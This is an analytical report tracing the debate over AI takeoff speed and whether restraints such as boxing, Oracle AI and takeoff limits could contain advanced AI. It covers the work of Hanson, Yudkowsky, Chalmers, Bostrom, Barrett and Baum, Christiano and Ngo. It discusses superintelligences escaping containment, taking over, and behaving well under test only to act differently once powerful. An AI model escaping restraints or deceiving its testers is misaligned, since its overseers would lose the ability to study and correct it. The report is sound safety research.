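He drew two lessons from this. The first is that the returns on improving a mind had not run out by the time evolution reached humans. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The second is that human intelligence is probably nowhere near a ceiling, because humans are roughly the least intelligent creatures that could have built a civilisation. If some smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough, he wrote, people would be having this debate at that lower level of intelligence.

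Yudkowsky also thought that the human mind had so many visible flaws that there was plenty of room to improve on it. He thought scientists spent most of their effort following false leads and clinging to silly ideas, and that avoiding this would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson didn't see how that followed, and replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

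Hanson later gave a different explanation of the human advantage over chimpanzees. He wrote in 2014 that human brains are not very different from those of other primates, but different enough for people to copy one another's innovations on a large scale. On this account, a human who grew up alone would not be much of a threat to anybody, and an AI that kept its discoveries to itself would give up the sharing that made humans powerful. Christiano later objected that AI companies, unlike evolution, are trying to produce something good at technology.

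The comparison is also hard to turn into a takeoff speed. The same article tries to do so by supposing that AI research since 1955 corresponds to 500 million years of animal evolution. Seven million years would then correspond to about one year, so AI would take about a year to go from chimpanzee level to human level. The article calls this comparison very unlikely and forced. The human case does show that a modest change in a brain can vastly change what its owner can do. This is worrying for people restraining an AI even if progress is slow, because the next modest change might take the AI past the restraint limit.

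### Many small innovations

Hanson began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought the scenario of an AI in a basement needed to pass the same test.

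The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an astonished audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if tools that improve tools could put a small group far ahead of everyone else, they should have done so for this team. But the tools didn't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson explained the team's limited progress by arguing that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights besides the few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

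Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Engelbart's inventions did not make his team much faster at inventing, whereas an AI works directly on the system that does the inventing. This is a reasonable reply, but on this account Yudkowsky would also have predicted Engelbart's failure, so the failure is little evidence for or against either view.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many minor ones. It shrinks if competitors can copy each other, use shared standards that let them understand what they copy, or need one another's products. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on the list but disagreed about which factors would apply to AI.

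Hanson thought history suggested that leads would be small. At Jane Street he described three times when growth suddenly became a hundred or more times faster: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, because they had few ways to trade or share techniques with them. Farming came closer to an even split, with early farmers taking some land and their neighbours on the rest copying and intermarrying with them. Edinburgh, one of the places where the Industrial Revolution began, prospered from it but did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, though its regions needed each other. Hanson attributed the trend towards smaller leads mainly to information leaking more easily, which he expected to continue.

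Yudkowsky thought an AI that redesigns itself would be more like the origin of life or of human brains than like the start of farming or industry. He also disputed that AI projects shared much. In 2011 he thought they wrote nearly all their own code and were more like species, which exchange genes only among their own members, than like countries that trade.

History has too few precedents to settle how large a lead one system would gain. People who reason from farming and industry expect a modest lead, while those who reason from life and brains expect a total one.

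Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, which a mind does with thousands of separate modules. To become much better at everything, a project would have to improve thousands of modules faster than the whole rest of the world, which is also trying to improve them. Better software may well help people write better software, but the project gains no lead if outsiders benefit nearly as much. Hiding its work would stop others from copying it, but then the project would have nothing to sell, and so less money to grow.

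In the same piece he imagined someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging himself an industry and waving it about in the town square.

Most of their disagreement came from different views of how minds work. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mainly on architecture, the basic design that lets a mind learn, and that architecture came from deep insights, so a small team might have the last such insight before anyone else. In nine years of AI research, Hanson had never seen one architecture do hugely better than other reasonable ones. He thought most of a mind's power came from its content, which takes a long time to collect and which no small team could collect alone.

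### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind published a rough test case. Its program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. Within three days it played better than the version of AlphaGo that had learned partly from human games and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Yudkowsky wrote that DeepMind's result favoured his side. DeepMind had discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and got a stronger player with a simpler design than before. If such knowledge mattered as much as Hanson believed, the program should have been much worse without it. Yudkowsky expected Hanson's defenders to reply that Go is a closed game in which a computer can generate all the experience it needs. He answered that people also had everything they needed to learn Go, and it still took them centuries.

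Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that were superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting statistical trends, but that these had not brought computers close to general intelligence. He considered AlphaGo Zero a valuable addition but doubted that it was anywhere near the last tool anyone would need.

AlphaGo Zero showed that a machine can go from beginner to superhuman in days without relying on accumulated human knowledge. But Go has fixed rules and a computer can determine immediately who has won, while running a business or designing a weapon involves other people and slow experiments. AlphaGo Zero also got no better at redesigning itself during its three days of training, so it offered little evidence about recursive self-improvement.

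### A year to destroy it

Towards the end of the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky said that his core argument did not depend on a hard takeoff being extremely fast. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He considered the whole range from a week to a century narrow, and thought a foom that took two years would support his argument just as well.

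In a comment on this post, printed under his name in the debate book, Hanson wrote that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, "that might give the world a year to destroy it." Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping something secret for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of."

So Hanson's year depends on somebody outside the project finding out, and on the AI looking dangerous enough by then for people to act. One reader pointed out that growth along an upward-bending curve looks unimpressive most of the time. On the curve given by Yudkowsky's own equation, speed is inversely proportional to the time left. In a two-year foom, the AI would be only twice as fast after one year as when it began, four times as fast after 18 months, and 24 times as fast with one month left. People who waited for an obvious emergency would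 have weeks to respond. Another reader thought that a longer foom made it more likely that a second AI would be taking off elsewhere at the same time.

Yudkowsky's reply is weaker than it looks in one respect. Secrecy hides the AI from the rest of the world but not from its makers, who have the full two years to study it, slow it down or switch it off. Yudkowsky and Hanson had already disagreed six days earlier about whether that would do any good.

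### Restraining one machine

Most of what Hanson wrote in the debate concerns society at large and how projects, firms or nations could keep any one of them from dominating the rest. He discussed restraining a particular machine in the comment about the two-year foom and in a post of 5 December 2008. In the post he separated the worry that a project might win the race and treat the losers badly from the worry that the AI it built might turn on its creators. For the race between projects, he proposed that they share information, join forces or buy shares in one another, so that nobody would mind too much who won.

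Yudkowsky said that the product was his main concern. Hanson then added that the people running a project already had good reason not to build something that would rebel. But a really destructive AI would harm many others besides its makers, he thought, and this might justify some wider regulation. He saw the main danger as leaders who were overconfident that their creatures were under control. If every project agreed that the problem was very serious, he thought they would take nearly the right precautions: isolating their creatures, testing their values and slowing development enough to keep track of it. He suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might help produce such an agreement.

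Yudkowsky replied that this would not work. An AI might modify itself a billion times in a row, and its final values had to survive every change. Those values also had to be exactly right, because omitting or distorting a single one could turn a utopia into its opposite. Meeting either requirement took mathematics that nobody had yet, and without it "all good guys are helpless". Testing could not replace the mathematics, because an AI under test, like the one trained on smiling faces, is not in the situation it will face once it is powerful.

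Hanson asked why watching creatures develop through near-human levels, and slowing them down as needed, would reveal nothing about their later values. The book prints no answer beneath the post, but a few days later Yudkowsky wrote that testing is not sufficient to *guarantee* that an AI has the right values. That is probably true, and it is a much more modest claim than that testing is useless. Someone who has watched an AI for three years has no guarantee, but may have caught it cheating several times and learned which of its makers' ideas were wrong.

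Hanson's proposal would be hard to follow in the world he expected, where many firms are close together and one that slows down to test its AI will fall behind. His condition was that all projects agree about the danger, which is harder the more projects there are. In Yudkowsky's basement scenario, a team with a long lead could take its time, provided it was careful and knew it had the lead.

### Law, trade and rivals

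Hanson presented a broader alternative to designed goals in 2009. He asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would like in the future, and most wanted them weak, short-lived, easily killed and without values of their own. Experts at a workshop the same week were happy for robots to be powerful but thought it vital that they have the right values. Hanson disagreed with both groups.

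Hanson asked his readers to imagine having to emigrate. A sensible person would want a country with good things to buy, where people paid for their skills and nobody robbed them. They would not look for a country of stupid and sickly people, or choose one by how its citizens answered a survey about values. He thought people should judge robots in the same way. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be as capable as possible and to obey the law, because then they make good trading partners. Once robots are far ahead, humans are more like pensioners choosing where to retire. They have little to sell, so they need their property to be respected. If the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, he thought, humans could have a long and prosperous retirement.

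The LessWrong post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* partly agrees with Hanson. Two people who each care about their own pleasures can get along well without sharing tastes. But an AI that wanted people to flourish would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Hanson could accept that and still think that nobody knows how to build such an AI, while people have long experience with law.

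Law is only partly an external restraint in the sense used here. A court can restrain an AI by having it switched off, whatever the AI's goals. A fine deters an AI only if it wants to keep its money, though the AI need not be benevolent. Both penalties need someone able to enforce them. When robots are much more capable than people, the enforcers will have to be other robots. Hanson's plan therefore relies on his view that no single robot will get far ahead. If Yudkowsky was right about foom, there would be one AI and no one able to enforce the law against it.

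Even if no single system jumped ahead, robots might obey the law among themselves but deny humans its protection. European settlers respected one another's property deeds while taking land from the people who already lived there. Hanson answers that denying anyone the protection of a shared law is risky, since each robot might wonder whether it would be next. This argument seems more convincing while humans and robots share courts and banks than it would after the robots had built their own.

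Hanson also did not expect people to stay in charge forever. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an account of a conversation with him, Hanania writes that Hanson doubts foom but still predicts that artificial life will eventually conquer the earth, and that its rulers are unlikely to be very similar to us. Hanson hoped for peaceful relations with them, a more modest goal than Yudkowsky's and perhaps an easier one to achieve.

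Hanson's view also leaves less calendar time than "gradual" suggests. If the world economy doubled every month, the fast end of the range he predicted, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. By December, a laboratory would be using restraints it designed in January on vastly more advanced systems. But other AIs would be getting faster too, and some of them could monitor the laboratory's systems, as long as they had reason to report what they saw.

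## Restraints as a temporary measure, 2010 to 2016

Between 2010 and 2016, several writers agreed with Yudkowsky that restraints probably couldn't hold a superintelligence, but thought they might be worth having on the weaker systems that came before it. According to this stopgap argument, a restraint that is bound to fail eventually can still give people time to study early systems and work on their goals.

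The philosopher David Chalmers had sounded more hopeful about restraints in a 2009 talk in New York. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about the talk, he thought the most plausible way to get far beyond human intelligence was to let programs evolve in a simulated world. He also thought this was the safest way, because people would monitor that world and could control the effects. A report of the talk in The New Atlantis adds that he considered it impractical to constrain the AIs themselves, since they would be so hard to predict, and proposed ongoing control instead.

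Chalmers was more pessimistic in the published version, *The Singularity* (2010), where he called a simulated world from which nothing leaks out "an unattainable ideal", because an AI is of no use to people who never observe it and can influence them once they do. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. But he thought it reasonable to expect "at least an initial period" in which people could observe early systems without giving them control over the world.

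### The initial period

How long restraints stay useful depends on how quickly AI passes through three levels. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He has some hope of restraining the first two and almost none of restraining the third. He assumes that each step will take no longer than decades, which he considers conservative. He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable, and mentions that some people expect the second step to take days. "Within decades" is only an upper limit, so his argument doesn't guarantee any minimum time for watching the early systems.

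He also gives an example of an extreme takeoff. As in Yudkowsky's story of engineers running on ever-faster computers, each machine thinks twice as fast as the last and so builds its successor in half the time. Here, each machine is also 10% more intelligent than the last. The first successor would take two years to build, and the whole infinite series would take four. After three and a half years, the newest machine would be eight times as fast as the first but only a third more intelligent. The first machine with more than twice the original intelligence would arrive less than six days before the four years ended. So even in this takeoff, people would spend most of the four years with machines near the starting level of intelligence and have almost no time to learn about the later ones.

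Chalmers sees restraint as a way to check an AI before releasing it. Even designers who have tried to make an AI benign should verify that they succeeded. If the AI seems safe and useful, they can relax the restraints in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving it a body and access to its own code. He suggests they might have to decide whether to do this around the time AI systems start designing others as intelligent as themselves.

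If the AI seems dangerous, its makers can leave it isolated. Chalmers worries that switching it off would be a form of genocide if the simulated world contained conscious AIs, but he thinks people could still run the simulation more slowly while they work on other systems. This would lengthen the initial period. At a hundredth of normal speed, an AI that would have taken a year to design its successor would take a century.

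Chalmers also describes a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first AIs strongly dislike creating further AIs, and people study each generation before they allow the next. Like the cooperative version of Yudkowsky's improvements counter, this approach relies on the AI's own values. He thinks it is very far from foolproof but might improve the odds.

Chalmers expects financial, intellectual and military competition to push developers towards ignoring constraints that would delay them. He asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent the creation of AI. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

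### Medium term and long term

Chalmers wanted to restrain an AI long enough to inspect it, but people might also hope to use an AI while it stays restrained. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. They thought even this narrow approach presented considerable challenges. They were concerned that AI ability may go far beyond human level, a concern that does not depend on takeoff speed. If people want to keep consulting an Oracle after it becomes superintelligent, its restraints must still work at the stage when Chalmers expected restraints to fail.

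A 2013 LessWrong post, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (SI is the Singularity Institute), made a more limited request, for AI "boxing", or confinement, tools that would be "usable in the pre-explosion stage". That avoids the hardest case, but it assumes that AI becomes dangerous enough to need confining before the intelligence explosion begins. If a weak program could start the explosion, as Yudkowsky feared, AI might be harmless throughout that stage, and the tools would be useful mainly if they could also stop the explosion from starting.

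The most systematic version of this division of labour comes from Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of fields, including new ones. They sort the proposals for dealing with it into measures for society, external constraints on its behaviour, and internal designs that would make it safe. Then they pick out the most promising for two periods:

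- In the medium term, they favour regulation, merging people with machines, confinement, Oracle AI and deliberate weaknesses in an AI's motivation.
- In the long term, they favour human-like architectures and value learning, in which an AI learns what people value.

Confinement appears only in the first list, and both long-term proposals concern internal design. Sotala and Yampolskiy also count Oracle AI as internal design, although other writers treat it as confinement. In this report, an AI is under an external restraint if it can do nothing except answer questions, but not if it merely wants to do nothing else.

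Sotala and Yampolskiy allow for different takeoff speeds and describe two ways AGI could become a catastrophic risk. In one, people gradually hand over more jobs and decisions to AGIs until replacing the AGIs would be very hard, even if they no longer obeyed. In the other, AGIs suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent, perhaps because a breakthrough lets them run on much less hardware, because they design ever-faster computers, or because they become good enough at improving their own software.

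The two lists are easier to use if takeoff is gradual. Researchers could then rely on confinement for years while they worked on value learning, though a company that kept its AGI confined would face competitors that had put theirs to work. If takeoff is sudden, the medium term might end on the day of the breakthrough, before the long-term methods are finished.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) appeared too late for the survey to cover. He divides methods of control into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. He regards capability control as at best a temporary and auxiliary measure. Unless people plan to keep a superintelligence confined forever, he argues, they will have to master motivation selection. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, so "temporary" could mean anything from a few hours to a few years.

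### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Engineers use fault trees to study how something like a nuclear power station might fail. They put the accident at the top and the events that could cause it underneath, joining them with "and" if all of them must happen and "or" if any one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree from the existing literature. The accident at the top is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, and it requires six conditions together:

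- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Somebody builds a "seed" AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it.

"Containment" here means any measure that keeps a superintelligence from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to dominate the world. Barrett and Baum divide it into takeoff limits, which keep an AI from improving itself into a superintelligence, and superintelligence containment, which restrains one that already exists. The latter fails if the developers never build it, perhaps because they think it wouldn't work, or if the superintelligence escapes.

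Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* superintelligence containment fails. In the next sentence, they restate this to say that a superintelligence gains the advantage if an AI takes off *and* nobody contains the result. The difference between "or" and "and" is large. They attach no probabilities to the tree, so the figures below are invented and based on the assumption that the two failures are independent.

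| Chance that takeoff limits fail | Chance that superintelligence containment fails | Containment fails overall, with "and" | Containment fails overall, with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 49.5% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 95% |
| 10% | 99% | 9.9% | 99.1% |

"And" fits their definition better, because a contained superintelligence has no decisive advantage. With "and", if containment of a superintelligence is nearly certain to fail, the overall risk is almost the same as the risk that takeoff limits fail. Making containment ten times as likely to hold (second row) therefore barely reduces the overall risk, while better takeoff limits (third row) reduce it a great deal. This means people who build restraints should concentrate on the time before there is a superintelligence.

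The argument for restraints as a stopgap works only if the conditions are joined by "and". With "or", containment is nearly certain to fail whatever anyone does about takeoff, and people would have to rely on the AI's goals or on deterring it. Barrett and Baum report that Bostrom thought nothing could deter a superintelligence with a decisive advantage. In that case people could rely only on the AI's goals, which is close to Yudkowsky's position.

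The tree accounts for speed under takeoff limits, which fail if an AI gets past the limits on either a hard or a soft takeoff. Barrett and Baum define a hard takeoff as one too fast for people to intervene, and a soft takeoff as one slow enough for them to intervene significantly. Limits on a hard takeoff therefore have to be in place before it starts and work without human action, as the improvements counter would. People can adjust the limits on a soft takeoff while it is happening. Barrett and Baum also suggest enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up with AI, but only for soft takeoffs, since a hard one would be too fast even for enhanced humans.

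Suppose two forecasters both put the chance that takeoff limits fail at 43%. The first thinks there is a 40% chance that the soft limits fail and a 5% chance that the hard ones do, while the second reverses these figures. If staff could halve the risk of a soft failure by stepping in during takeoff, the first forecaster's total would fall to 24%, but the second's would fall only to 41.5%. The first forecaster therefore has much more reason to pay for the staff.

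Takeoff speed also affects work on an AI's goals. Some researchers wanted mathematical proof that the goals were safe before anyone launched the AI. Others wanted to train it with rewards and punishments as it grew, much as parents raise a child. Such training is possible only in a soft takeoff, so Barrett and Baum put more weight on the initial design if a hard takeoff is likely.

Drawing on earlier papers, Barrett and Baum suggest that a seed AI built early would run on slower hardware, so its takeoff would tend to be slower and easier to contain. But its makers would have had less time to work out how to give it safe goals. People who rely on restraints therefore have some reason to want the first seed AI built early, while people who rely on safe goals have reason to want it built late.

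The tree does not show how long a restraint lasts before it fails. Takeoff limits that hold for ten years and then give way count as a failure, just like limits that give way on the first evening. The benefit of those ten years can appear only under another condition, that people fail to make the AI's goals safe. Suppose both parts of containment are certain to fail eventually. If they fail at once, people have an 80% chance of getting the goals wrong, but after ten years of studying restrained systems the chance is 40%. With the other conditions unchanged, the delay halves the risk of catastrophe, provided somebody spends the ten years working on the AI's goals.

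### What the position concedes

People who hold the stopgap position accept much of Yudkowsky's argument. If restraints fail against a superintelligence, its goals have to be safe by the time it exists, and a project that has only restraints has no plan for that point. Chalmers describes AI with provably benign values as an ideal to aim for, though he thinks it optimistic to expect the first AI to come about that way. Temporary restraints also give no protection if takeoff is over before anyone has looked at the early systems.

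It accepts Hanson's 2008 suggestion that people can learn from watching AIs pass through near-human levels and slowing them down where necessary. But Yudkowsky's objection that a weak AI's good behaviour may be misleading still applies.

Accepting this position does not mean accepting Hanson's larger claim that people could live safely alongside much more capable machines as long as the machines obeyed the law. Chalmers worries that an AI far more powerful than people, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws. He adds that the AI's own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

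## The case for gradual progress since 2018

The stopgap argument works only if AI stays moderately superhuman long enough for people to study it, and those who made it between 2010 and 2016 gave little reason to expect this. Paul Christiano gave one in his essay *Takeoff speeds*, published on 24 February 2018. He argued that AI would transform the world before anybody built a superintelligence, and that the change would take years. *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace 2018), published the same day, introduced a collection of arguments for expecting a jump. Grace thought a small group or an AI could take over the world without a jump, but that this was less likely.

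### A slightly worse version first

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to build. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one. If both premises are true, the world will have "merely very powerful" AI for some time before it has superintelligence. Christiano guessed that such AI might make the world economy grow by 50% a year, and that incredibly powerful AI would follow after some years, rather than months or decades.

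The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Nearly everything has some cruder forerunner, but the forerunner may be useless. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of half a word processor, which is a step towards a word processor but doesn't help anyone write a letter. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky goes through Christiano's essay passage by passage, granting that the first premise is usually true in some sense but rejecting the second.

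One reason to believe the second premise is that people can make up for what an AI lacks. If an AI can do 80% of a job, a company can have an employee do the rest. Wild animals have no such help, so they have to be competent at everything they need to do to survive.

Christiano thought this pattern had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He said he would be fairly persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be a jump. He answered several of the arguments for a fast takeoff by pointing out that a slightly worse AI would come first. If an AGI can improve itself, so can its predecessor, only more slowly. If scaling up a trained model produces a leap, somebody will have trained a smaller model first.

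AI Impacts also argues that the ease of copying an AGI need not cause a jump in the world's total intelligence. Once somebody has built one AGI, running a million copies takes little further work, but this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer on earth, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

This case is simpler than Hanson's because it doesn't depend on minds consisting of thousands of separate modules. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff roughly a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

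### The economic test

Christiano's economic test counts takeoff as slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before it begins its first one-year doubling. He expected the same pattern for other intervals, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. In AI Impacts' general version, an economy that doubles in *n* years should already have completed a doubling in 4*n* years or less.

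An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while one that grows by 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double. So even the slow takeoff involves growth far beyond anything in living memory. In the fast takeoff Christiano argued against, growth goes from 3% to 3,000% a year without a period of growth around 30%.

The table applies the test to three invented takeoffs.

| | Growth in years 1 to 4 | Growth in year 5 | Total growth in years 1 to 4 | Result |
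|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% | 100% | 157% | Slow |
| B | 3%, 3%, 3%, 84% | 100% | 101% | Slow |
| C | 3%, 3%, 3%, 30% | 100% | 42% | Fast |

Takeoff B counts as slow, although nothing unusual happens until the fourth year. Most of the people in charge of restraints would not call it slow, because they would have one year of visible upheaval before the economy began to double annually.

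A smooth rise in AI can also fail the test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. Suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of the economy and quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total growth stays below 8% for three years and reaches 19% in the fourth. The first one-year doubling begins midway through the fifth year, after output has grown by only about two thirds in the previous four years. This takeoff counts as fast even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

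Christiano also pointed out that AI has a larger impact sooner in a slow takeoff, because the takeoff starts earlier. If superintelligence arrives in 2050, the economy might still be growing at 3% in 2049 in a fast takeoff, while in a slow one weaker AI systems might already have doubled the economy between 2043 and 2047. Christiano therefore thought the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence. He pictured AGI arriving in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening", while his opponents pictured it arriving in a world much like that of 2018.

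Yudkowsky objected that the date of superintelligence is not fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later than he does, so they also tend to expect AI's large effects at a later date. He is right that the comparison depends on what one holds constant. Christiano's point still matters for planning restraints, because he expects the first systems that need them to come well before superintelligence, when companies are already making a great deal of money from AI.

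### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison with chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had used against Hanson. Chimpanzees are in some sense only slightly less capable than humans, but they have not built cities at all. If the AI just before AGI is like a chimpanzee, it will be nearly useless, and the second premise is false.

He answered that chimpanzees are bad at science and technology because evolution was not selecting for either. A chimpanzee's success depends on other things, so there might be a simple change that evolution never favoured but that would make chimpanzees far better at designing tools or building up a culture. Evolution also doesn't select for skills that will matter only to an animal's distant descendants. It acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know to the next generation, even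 if their group gains enormously.

AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system useful. The AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would therefore be very different from a real one. Christiano thought that anyone with sole access to such an AI in 2018 could almost certainly have used it to dominate the world. He concluded that human evolution is weak evidence about whether AI capabilities will jump. Traits that evolution selects for change gradually, but abilities it is not selecting for can change very quickly, as often happens in human technology too.

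AI Impacts gives much the same answer and suspects, like Hanson, that humans owe much of their success to sharing what they learn.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, named this the "changing selection pressures argument" in 2020 and criticised it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He split it into two claims and gave each what he called a very rough probability. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AIs.

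On the first claim, Ngo considered why no other animal has anything like human culture:

- Culture may not be very useful to animals with less general and social intelligence than humans (40%).
- It may be useful to them, but evolution may not select for it directly (45%).
- It may be too complicated for them to acquire (15%).

Only the explanation about selection fits Christiano's answer well. Language is no use to a speaker without a listener, and the listener has to worry about lies. Ngo wasn't sure that these problems were enough to hold culture back, because other kinds of cooperation seem to have started among relatives and spread. But he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills if people bred them for those skills over a few thousand years.

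If culture was useless to less intelligent animals, there may have been a real threshold. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how accurately individuals copy one another. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes on average at the tenth learner. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture suddenly useful. AI might cross a similar threshold even if its developers had always been trying to make it useful. The same is true if culture was too complicated for those animals, since an AI might then gain some important skills quickly once it had the skills they depend on.

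On the second claim, Ngo doubted that people would be much better than evolution at spotting simple improvements. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also suspected that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

He gave three reasons why AI might differ from other technologies. Computing power was growing exponentially, so an overlooked insight might produce a bigger jump if somebody found it later, when more computing power was available. Researchers also set up a training process that adjusts a neural network automatically, rather than designing the network in detail, and they understand the result poorly, which makes it easier to miss something important. And they may be unable to train directly for the abilities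 they want. If they instead train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader skills emerge, training could go wrong in the same way that evolution did with chimpanzees.

In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a discussion of Ngo's first claim, a commenter replied that such changes probably did exist, and that the issue was whether we should expect people to miss the equivalent changes in AI. That seems right, and it makes Ngo's point about training the most worrying of his three. A laboratory can look for a missing skill for years without knowing how to train for it, then find that a larger model has picked it up by accident. Staff would then be restraining a system with an ability that no earlier system had.

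Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He called Christiano's answer plausible but far from fully convincing, and later gave a more specific version of it in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He argued that chimpanzees evolved without any culture that built up over generations, so natural selection had little to act on. AIs learn from human language and writing from the beginning, so later systems will not make a sudden gain by starting to do so.

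*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* explains the human leap in a similar way. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it dies with them because they can pass information to their descendants only through their genes. Once humans could also pass on what they had learned, knowledge began to accumulate thousands of times over. If this caused the leap, it could happen only once, and AI starts from a point after it has already happened.

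### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts tried to measure how often technologies improve in sudden jumps. Its researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have done so and looked for historical data on the most likely ones (AI Impacts, 2019). Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including building heights, the speed of transatlantic messages and the strength of computer chess programs.

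The researchers measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, as Barnett does. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the invention came 95 years early. A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years is "moderate", and one of at least 100 years is "large". The researchers called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to plainly break with it.

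| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All discontinuities | 88 | 39 |
| Robust discontinuities | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with any discontinuity, out of 38 | 20 | 15 |
| Trends with a robust discontinuity, out of 38 | 16 | 12 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that account for the 14 large, robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that superconducts at unusually high temperatures. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight.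 The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

How rare jumps are depends on whether one counts trends or new records. Nearly a third of the trends contained a large, robust discontinuity at some point, but such discontinuities made up only 1.4% of new records in an average trend. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Two of the trends concern AI, the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and performance in image recognition, and neither contains a discontinuity of even ten years. The image recognition trend includes the neural network AlexNet's well-known win in 2012, but the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

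Much smaller jumps than these might matter for restraints. In 2007 the best chess program improved by a little over five years' worth of progress at once, which is too little for AI Impacts to count. If AI on its existing trend would take three years to get from the danger threshold to the restraint limit, a jump of three years' progress could remove the whole period in which restraints are useful. The faster AI is already improving, the more ability a jump of a given number of years adds, so a low count of hundred-year jumps is only modestly reassuring.

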